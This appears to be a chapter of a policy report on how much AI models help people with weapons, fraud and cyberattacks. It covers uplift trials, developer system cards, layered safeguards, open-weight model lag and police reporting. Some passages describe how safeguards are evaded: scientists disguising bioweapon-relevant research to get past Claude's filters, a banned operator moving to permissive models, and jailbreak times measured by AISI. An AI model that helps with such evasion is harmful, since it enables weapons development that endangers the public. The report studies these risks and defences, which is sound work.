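Sellers and governments control many of the materials needed to make these weapons. For example, some companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for. The work also takes suitable equipment and a place to use it. Suppliers and neighbours may notice any of this.

The need for hands-on skill is a less visible barrier. People who have worked in a laboratory for years can tell when a sample looks wrong and which small mistakes matter, but they would struggle to write down everything they know. A beginner can follow accurate instructions and still fail for weeks without knowing which step went wrong.

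Romero-Severson and colleagues think that in biology, an untrained person is often held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, where international controls on the material that fuels a bomb provide much of the protection. Living things occur in nature and can reproduce, so protection in biology depends less on scarce material and more on scarce skill.

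It is uncertain how much of that skill a model can teach. While preparing their pilot study at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based model they eventually used seemed to fix this problem, though some people found that its long answers slowed the work down.

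Five novices then attempted a harmless three-day procedure using that model, while five others used only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Specialists stepped in when people got stuck, so neither total measures what the novices could have done alone.

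### The first controlled trials

In one of the earliest controlled tests, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. But a test with 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect, and the models dated from summer 2023. A classroom exercise from the same year showed that chatbots could give non-scientists dangerous information, but it had no comparison group.

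Those results are now out of date. Two more ambitious studies of novices came out in February 2026 and seem at first to contradict each other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* took place in a laboratory, while participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* worked entirely at computers.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
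| Novices | 153 | 57 (10 on written questions, 47 on coding tasks) |
| Work | Five hands-on tasks | Eight sets of questions and computer tasks |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Result without models | 5 of 76 completed the core tasks (6.6%) | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with models | 4 of 77 completed the core tasks (5.2%) | Just over 17% accuracy |
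| Ratio | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | About 3.5 |

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The volunteers in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it. The volunteers had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, a safe stand-in for producing a virus.

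The ratio of 0.79 means that novices who had a model completed the core sequence about a fifth less often, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in the whole trial. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without a model, the interval allows for between about 1.6 and 17 percent succeeding with one. The trial is good evidence that models from 2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It leaves open whether they more than doubled a novice's chances or reduced them.

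Several other measures point to a modest benefit. Most participants completed one core task: 69 percent of the group with models and 55 percent of the group without. The group with models also finished it about six days sooner. The researchers then divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of one core task.

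The researchers then combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had committed to in advance. Getting further before failing could still matter outside a trial, because a person stuck near the end after eight weeks might succeed with another two months.

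The nine successes also make the trial's results less reassuring. Five people with little laboratory experience completed the core sequence in about 156 hours of work, without AI or a teacher. They had advantages that an attacker would lack, including the laboratory itself, but a few determined people were able to overcome the skill barrier.

### Why novices can answer better and do no better

Models helped much more with tasks done at a computer. The computer-based study had scores from experts working without AI for four of its eight sets of tasks, and novices with models beat those experts on three of the four. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Safeguards were a minor obstacle, since about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive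 information.

Both results can be true because a model can supply everything a written question requires, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the answer. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what to do with your hands.

Time may also have narrowed the gap. A model that answers a hard question at once helps a lot when someone has only an afternoon, but someone with eight weeks can find much of the answer by searching. Suppose that 80 percent of unaided people eventually learn the right procedure, and that a tenth of those who learn it can carry it out, so that 8 percent succeed overall. A model that taught everyone the procedure would raise overall success only to 10 percent, unless it also helped people carry the procedure out.

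The models in the trial gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work, but they often recommended the wrong materials for one core task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, and these requests were correct about as often. By the last week, participants without models had become more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with models had become less convinced that it did.

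All of this evidence concerns models from 2025. The computer-based study used OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A later model that recommended the right materials would remove one of the difficulties the trial recorded, but users would still need practice, so the gain in the laboratory might still be much smaller than the gain on computer-based tasks.

### Amazon's study of all four weapon types

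Most research on CBRN uplift concerns biology, but Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon covered all four weapon types. In it, 527 non-experts each wrote plans for one type. For each type, one group used only internet search, another had a model from the beginning, and a third wrote plans using only search, then revised them with a model on a second day.

This design separates help with making a plan from help with revising one. The team measured the first by comparing plans that people wrote from scratch with the model to all the plans that people wrote using search alone. It measured the second by comparing each revised plan with the same person's earlier version. For at least one weapon type, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans could have come from having a second day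 to think.

Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans blind. Technical experts judged whether the science was correct and complete. Experts on terrorism and organised crime judged whether the plotter could carry out the practical side and avoid the police. At least four graders scored each plan, and another scored it if two of them disagreed widely.

The team counted uplift as material if one or more of these scores rose by at least 10 percent of its scale. The rise also had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and to appear both in making plans and in revising them.

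| Weapon type | Model-assisted plans with instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift over search |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

Experts rated the model's teaching almost equally highly for chemical and radiological plans, but the model gave people a material advantage over search only for the radiological ones. In the chemical exercise, it helped people improve the practical side of existing plans but didn't help enough when they started from nothing, so the result didn't meet the team's criterion for a material advantage.

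That rule guards against false alarms, including any that the extra day might have caused. But it could also miss a model that helps only people who already have a plan, and they may be closer to acting than people who start without one. The study could also have missed smaller effects because each group had between 35 and 49 people.

"Material uplift" in the radiological row means that the model made a meaningful difference to at least one part of a plan, not that the plan would have worked. Even with the model's help, the experts' lowest average estimate of the chance that a plan would end in the delivery of a weapon was 23 percent for radiological plans and between 7 and 11 percent for the other three types. The experts judged written plans because testing them would have been unethical. The nuclear exercise covered only obtaining and moving material, so its result does not apply to building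 a bomb.

The differences between weapon types may not all come from the model, because each type had its own scenario and entry rules, and participants in the nuclear scenario needed no relevant education. But the variation is large enough to support the team's conclusion that developers have to test each type separately, since a good result for biological weapons doesn't guarantee one for the others.

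The study took place before the model was released. Amazon then trained the model further not to give the kinds of help the study had identified, and updated its content filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

### What developers report about their newest models

Many developers release a model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested it and what risks they found. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could in effect replace the experts whose shortage now limits the development of new weapons.

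Anthropic's judgments have become less reassuring over the past 18 months. It switched on stronger CBRN protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In its own trials, each with only about ten people, the model had noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 between the same two levels, "with some uncertainty".

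The two cards may not apply quite the same threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a recent change to it. The judgment also depends heavily on the company's own tests. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for the higher level in May, by its account two models earlier. It urged the company to develop new tests with outsiders, run larger studies with people and commission independent risk assessments.

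The claim that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training does not contradict the laboratory trial, which measured what beginners achieved with models that are now more than a year old. The system card contains Anthropic's own judgment of a much stronger model, and the company has reason to err on the side of caution. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with a model of this generation, so Anthropic may be right, or it may be repeating the earlier mistake of expecting good answers to produce good laboratory work.

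Anthropic has responded by releasing the same model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to the other version, Mythos.

In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on the web, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. It did so as a precaution, acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", the level above "High", for cybersecurity. A rating in one domain does not carry over to another, so this is not evidence about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

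The most detailed outside comparison that includes Google covers an old model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked Google's report on that model, along with the reports on o3 and Claude 4, against the STREAM reporting standard. These reports were among the most detailed then available, but according to Gupta and colleagues, the work on STREAM found that no single report met all of the standard's criteria. If one company says its model passed and another says its model did not, the difference may lie in the tests.

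The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for recreating a biological weapon. The trial compared Reflection's model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which was already publicly available, rather than with internet search. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

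Comparing each new model only with existing ones can hide a gradual increase in how much models help. If each of ten successive models gives 10 percent more help than the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small difference, but the tenth model gives about 2.6 times as much help as the model that preceded the first.

### Scientists who concealed their use of Claude

The problem involves experts as well as novices. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant any harm, but they had got around its ban on use from their countries, and the company found efforts to disguise the research's purpose.

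In the first case, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research at a military research institute. This kind of research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending sensitive biology requests to more permissive models from other companies.

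Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a pathogen with pandemic potential. Filters restricted the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company judged the uplift limited because the models mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

A stronger model, Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application for a third user in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters did not stop it because the stated aim was to make a virus less dangerous, though the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to keep a virus dangerous. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. One told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep known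 weapons away from novices, so they let nearly all of this through.

It is hard to say how much this help matters for weapons development. Finishing a grant application in an hour saves time, but researchers would still have to run the experiments, and building a weapon would take more work after that. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

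Outside experts who saw the report in advance reacted more strongly. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than the evidence, since Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

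Scientists might not know that they are helping to develop weapons. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of the researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If a similar programme used chatbots today, its staff could describe their purpose honestly and pass any test of intent.

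### Precaution or physical barriers?

People who think physical barriers are the main obstacle can cite the laboratory trial. The organisers gave novices a laboratory, the materials and permission to be there, and about 94 percent still failed to complete a harmless substitute for part of the work. An attacker would have to obtain all of these without attracting attention, and would then face later stages that the trial did not include.

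The argument is convincing for a lone beginner with a 2025 model. It is much weaker for scientists like those in Anthropic's cases, who already have a laboratory, trained colleagues and an official reason to order supplies. A model mainly saves them time, and none of the human studies tested this kind of user. The argument is also weaker for groups, which can divide the work so that one member's practical skill makes up for another's lack of it.

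Supporters of precaution do not need to show that AI makes success likely. Suppose that 200 people try to make a biological weapon and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, in line with the laboratory trial's pooled estimate, that figure would rise to 24 percent. If AI multiplied it by 2.6, the top of the plausible range, the figure would be 41 percent. The trial's results are therefore compatible with a serious increase in danger.

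But the same calculation can also support the other side. If each person's chance of success without AI were one in ten million, the chance that anyone succeeds would rise from about one in 50,000 to one in 19,000, even with the larger multiplier. Much of the disagreement is about each person's chance without AI, which no uplift study measures. The lower that chance is, the less a given multiplier matters, unless AI removes several barriers at once.

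Filters meant to catch dangerous biology requests also stop people working on vaccines and treatments, because much of the vocabulary is the same. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The aim was to stop fewer legitimate requests by mistake. The company still blocked sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology, where the possible harm is greatest and where many researchers with a good reason to ask also work.

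## How far do safeguards reduce the help that actors get?

Filters like those on Anthropic's biology requests are one of several layers of protection that a provider can put around a closed model. The layers use different information, so one that works well against one crime can be nearly useless against another.

### What each layer can stop

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals apply to everyone, including someone who has just opened an account. But the model can usually see only the conversation, so refusals work best when the user's words reveal the purpose of the request.

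A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what the user sends or what the main model is about to send back. Checking the output can catch a dangerous answer to a question that looked harmless. Providers can adjust a filter without retraining the main model.

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model fails to refuse 20 percent of harmful requests and a filter fails to block 10 percent. If the failures are unrelated, 2 percent of harmful requests get past both, but if the model also fails to refuse every request that the filter misses, 10 percent do.

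Monitoring covers a whole account over time, so it can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. The provider can then ban the user, who loses an account and some time but often little more. For example, the operator of the biology platform that Anthropic banned returned within days.

Identity checks limit a sensitive model to people who can show who they are and why they need it, as Anthropic does with Mythos for biomedical research. They also make users easier to trace. But a check that confirms a virologist works at a hospital doesn't show what she will do with the model's answers.

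Finally, the provider can withdraw a model. This cuts off all users, legitimate as well as malicious, so it makes sense mainly for a serious fault that nothing else will fix.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that determined people can get round the safeguards on every system the institute had tested, but the effort required varies enormously. On biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, expert testers needed 10 minutes to get round one leading system's safeguards and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. A delay like that could stop someone who is acting on impulse, but it would hardly hinder an organisation with staff to spare.

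More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the difference between models to how much work the provider puts into its defences.

### Requests that stand out and requests that don't

Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a weapon, so a provider can refuse nearly all such requests without disappointing many users. But almost everyone who asks for code, a translation or a polite email is doing ordinary work, so refusing those requests would disappoint many users.

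Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of innocent ones. In a narrow subject where 100 of 1,000 requests are malicious, it blocks 95 malicious requests and 9 innocent ones. Among a million coding requests, of which 100 are malicious, it blocks 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. A real filter for code would probably do worse, since a program that tests a network for weaknesses looks the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed to the test.

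| Domain | What the provider typically sees | Safeguards that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Specialist questions from relatively few users | Refusals, filters, identity checks |
| Attack planning | Open threats, or everyday questions about places and equipment | Refusals, human review of whole conversations |
| Intrusion | Work that resembles authorised security testing | Account monitoring, identity checks |
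| Fraud | Friendly messages and translations | Monitoring for volume and repetition |
| Influence operations and surveillance | Posts, summaries and translations | Monitoring for linked accounts |
| Sexual abuse images | A written request or a photograph, then the image itself | Refusals, filters on the output |

Fraud calls for monitoring because each message can look like ordinary companionship even when the volume of messages does not, as with the China-based dating studio. But monitoring usually works late, because a pattern becomes visible only after the model has given the actor some help.

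Even when harmful requests are easy to recognize, protection depends on which ones developers have chosen to train their models to refuse. This may be why refusals in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot varied so much from one weapon to another.

### Open-weight models

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its use, ban users, check identities or withdraw the model. Refusals are the main safeguard left, and users can remove them. Some models have few effective safeguards to begin with. Kimi K3's did not block offensive cyber work in the British and American government tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

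The developer's best opportunity to act is therefore before release, when it can leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI describes early evidence that this prevents a model from learning some harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective this is in practice.

A developer can also test how dangerous its model could become if malicious actors retrained it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. The test is sensible because it doesn't assume that the safeguards will stay in place. But it covers only what OpenAI's team managed at the time, and other people can keep working on the same weights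 for years.

Websites that host models for download can also refuse to host versions that someone has modified for misuse, but this doesn't affect copies already in circulation. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) examine how mistakes by distributors, as well as developers and governments, could contribute to such an attack.

### How much time do safeguards on closed models buy?

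Safeguards on closed models can keep the most dangerous capabilities under control only until open-weight models catch up, and open-weight models are currently months behind rather than years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier.

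That figure includes the 29 days since Kimi's weights came out. The gap at release was 64 days, which better measures how long safeguards on closed models had kept that level of ability from people who wanted it without restrictions. Several other leading open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind at release. Companies may also have had equally capable models privately before releasing them, which would have given them and their partners longer to prepare.

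The lag is longer for computer attacks. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. In AISI's later tests, Kimi matched a closed model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights became available. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have already seen.

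A person who wants to run a model at home may have to wait longer, since the largest models need expensive hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer graphics cards had been catching up with the best systems within a year. Renting a server avoids that wait, but the server company then has a record of the customer.

A safeguard on a new closed model therefore delays attackers by roughly two to seven months, depending on the skill. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare before a capability becomes cheap and widely available. The delay is valuable only if they use it. In June 2026, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access to the strongest closed models could no longer keep such capabilities from attackers. He was right about the trend, but even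 a short delay was useful because software makers spent the following months fixing flaws at record rates.

The delay from restricting the newest closed model makes little difference to an offender who needs only a persuasive email or a fake photograph, because the necessary models are already public. The university phishing experiment used freely available models, and anyone can keep running an old image generator.

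### The case for open models

Organisations can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending confidential data to anyone, adapt it to their work, and pay only for the computing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists another benefit, that no provider can change or discontinue a model while people depend on it. The same permanence makes misuse impossible to reverse. Some safety research, including work by AISI staff, also needs the weights.

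Open models also help defenders who can't get access to restricted closed models. A small firm or a volunteer software project can use open models to look for its own security weaknesses, so strict limits on these models would affect such defenders as well as criminals.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that they have caused the disaster some people predicted. In October 2026 he argued that an accidental public release of Claude Mythos would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He said that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. But after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, Lambert (2026) admitted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he was nervous about the prediction, and thought "fine" might be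 the wrong word for what was coming.

Less than four weeks later, the NCSC announced the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, some of them using open models. That counts against the idea that little would change, but faster attacks on familiar weaknesses are close to what Lambert meant by an acceleration. Neither his argument nor this evidence shows what an equally open release would mean in biology, where one success could do far more damage and nobody can install a fix afterwards.

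### When should a provider call the police?

Providers close accounts in response to much of the misuse they detect, and they describe some cases in threat reports. If a conversation suggests that a user is likely to hurt someone, the provider also has to decide whether to tell the police. At OpenAI, a small team reads such conversations and reports those that show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

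In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. The company banned the user but did not alert the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at the local secondary school (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’*, 2026).

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers. Reviewers had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. OpenAI has since relaxed that standard, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon and a date in the same conversation. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the account today, it would report it. She also disclosed that the attacker had kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI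 discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia's government and the local school board have also sued. Their case relies on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. A referral in June 2025 would have given the police about eight months, but no one can know whether they would have found grounds to act.

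CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that voluntary promises like those in O'Leary's letter are not enough and that companies need enforceable duties. In June 2026, Canada's government introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to act responsibly. One safety advocate said the bill's effect would depend heavily on the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

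A looser standard for reporting will catch more dangerous people but also expose more harmless ones. If a company with 500 million users wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them, the police would receive the names of 5,000 people who had planned nothing, perhaps including novelists and people in a mental health crisis. People in distress who fear being reported could also stop talking at all, or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. In a country whose police pursue dissidents, a duty to report could endanger the government's critics.

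### Barriers outside the model

Some protections work no matter which AI model helped an attacker. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. The protection depends on how many suppliers take part, and in many countries screening is voluntary. It also doesn't protect against chemical or radiological weapons.

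For intrusions, the equivalent barrier is repairing the software. Even installing fixes within hours, as the NCSC advises, can be too late, because some software makers publish the repaired code before they send users the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes at this stage into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Users had no update to install at that point, and only the software maker can shorten the interval.

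Fraudsters still need the victim's money to reach them, however convincing their messages are. Banks can check that the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, and hold an unusual transfer long enough to ask about it. In October 2024 Britain began requiring payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's firm and the recipient's firm split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rule does not cover money sent directly to an account abroad.

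## Why does the same help matter more in some domains than in others?

Most kinds of misuse have a step like the fraudster's bank transfer, where AI helps much less. How much AI's help with the other steps matters depends on how hard that step is, how often people can try, how soon they learn from failure and how much damage one success does.

The table compares the domains on six properties. Its entries are judgments about typical cases, and a state may face quite different obstacles from a person acting alone. "Coordination" means running many tasks, accounts or AI agents at once.

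| Domain | What AI mainly supplies | Remaining bottleneck | How soon the actor learns the result | Possible attempts | Worst case | Defenders' use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code and intrusion | Labour, coordination, some knowledge | Finding a way through unnoticed | Seconds to days | Thousands | Essential services fail across a country | Strong, but repairs take time |
| Fraud and impersonation | Labour, persuasion | Getting the money out | Minutes to weeks | Thousands | Huge losses spread over many victims | Good at spotting phishing |
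| Sexual abuse images | Labour (the editing itself) | Almost none | Seconds | Practically unlimited | Lasting harm to very many people | Weak against new images |
| Influence operations | Labour, persuasion | An audience | Hours for views, often never for beliefs | Thousands | A close election changes hands | Limited |
| Surveillance | Labour | Power over the people watched | Often never | Whole populations | Persecution on a national scale | Almost none for the people watched |
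| Radicalisation | Persuasion | The listener's own motives | Months, if ever | Many conversations | A convert commits mass murder | Some, since chatbots can weaken beliefs |
| Attack planning | Knowledge | Weapon, nerve, secrecy | Often only during the attack | Usually one, more for armed groups | Hundreds of deaths or more | Some, with false alarms |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Knowledge | Hands-on skill, materials | Days to months | Few | An epidemic kills millions | Useful but slow |
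| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Knowledge | Controlled material | Months to years | Very few | A city destroyed | Some help in detecting secret programmes |

### How the domains differ

Knowledge helps only people who lack it, and persuasion is useful only to someone who has people to persuade. Extra labour is useful to almost anyone with a large task. A security service, for example, gains little from an explanation of how to watch dissidents, but a lot from software that reads their posts.

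AI help matters more for computer intrusion than for weapons, in large part because of what attackers still need once they have that help. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an intruder can work from a laptop, without the materials that governments can easily regulate.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an actor's resources to a ladder, and the point where a harm becomes feasible to a gate. AI adds rungs to the ladder, but actors start with different resources. For example, AI might help a state that already has nuclear scientists and industry, but it can't give an ordinary person the material for a bomb.

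Quick feedback lets an actor correct mistakes. An intruder may see an error message within seconds, while a propagandist can count views within a day but may never learn whether anyone changed their mind. AI developers also benefit from quick feedback. CSIS notes that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, so models have improved fastest in a domain where attackers also learn quickly.

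Repeated attempts can turn a poor chance of success into a good one. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Doubling the chance per attempt raises that to 87 percent. For someone who gets only one attempt, the same doubling raises the chance from 1 to 2 percent. Repetition helps less when every attempt fails for the same reason.

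The worst cases differ mainly in whether the damage can spread. A fraudster can take only what the victim has or can borrow, but an infectious disease can keep spreading after the attacker stops acting. Computer intrusions fall in between, since one flaw may expose thousands of organisations at once.

AI helps defenders more in computer security than in other domains. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Participants in work on cyber risk by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) expected such tools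 to improve software repair, but also expected more attacks that exploit human trust, such as impersonation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Software makers can send a fix to millions of machines, but a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and distribute. AI can also help police search for terrorists, though CSIS warns that it may lead them to suspect innocent people, because terrorism is rare and hard to predict.

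### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Consider an attempt with three steps, all of which must succeed. With invented chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.05, the chance of overall success is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005

or one in 200. If AI triples the first chance to 0.6, the total also triples, but only to 0.015. More than 98 percent of attempts still fail. A test of the first step alone would show success rising from 20 to 60 percent, which a reader could easily mistake for the chance of a successful attack.

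The third step is the bottleneck because it has the most room for improvement. Making it certain would multiply the total by 20, compared with 5 for the first step.

If AI made all three steps certain, one at a time, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.5 percent to 2.5, then 5, then 100 percent. Nearly all the increase would come with the last improvement, but only because the other two came first. A long period in which better models make little difference is therefore weak evidence that the next model will make little difference too.

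Biology may be in such a period. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol of those with only the internet. The eight-week laboratory trial found no significant gain in completing the work.

The steps of a real attack also affect one another, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* asks experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. It also allows for alternative routes. If AI finds a second, independent way past the third step, also with a 0.05 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0975. This nearly doubles the attack's overall chance of success, even though the original route is no easier.

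### Equal expected harm, different policies

The same paper estimates the yearly cost of a type of cyberattack by multiplying four factors:

expected harm = (actors) × (attempts per actor) × (chance of success) × (harm per success)

Because the four factors multiply, a 20 percent increase in each would roughly double the expected harm (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). In the modelling of nine kinds of cyberattack, no single factor mainly drove the increase from AI, though the results are meant to be illustrative. Human experts assessed only one scenario, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of success.

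The invented figures below show a frequent harm and a rare catastrophe, before and after AI raises the chance of success by a tenth.

| | Frequent harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10,000 | 10 |
| Attempts per actor each year | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of success | 1% → 1.1% | 0.01% → 0.011% |
| Successes each year | 10,000 → 11,000 | 0.001 → 0.0011 |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $100 billion |
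| Expected harm each year | $100 million → $110 million | $100 million → $110 million |

AI adds $10 million a year to the expected harm in both cases. But in the first case it adds 1,000 victims a year, so police and banks can see the problem growing, try a remedy and drop it if it fails. They can also compensate the victims. In the second case, AI raises the expected frequency of the catastrophe from about once in 1,000 years to about once in 900, a change that no record of past events could reveal.

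A government can wait for evidence of harm and still respond sensibly to frequent crimes. To prevent a catastrophe, it has to act before the first successful attack, for example by controlling materials or having models tested before release, and it may never know whether those measures worked. Some people would also spend more on preventing a catastrophe than its expected cost alone would justify, because a society can absorb many small losses more easily than one enormous loss.

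### How two early forecasts have held up

In 2023 the UK Government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* predicted that AI would mostly amplify existing risks, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. It also predicted that digital harms, including fraud, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse images, would be the most likely and have the greatest impact, and that physical supply chains would remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. The last two predictions have held up well.

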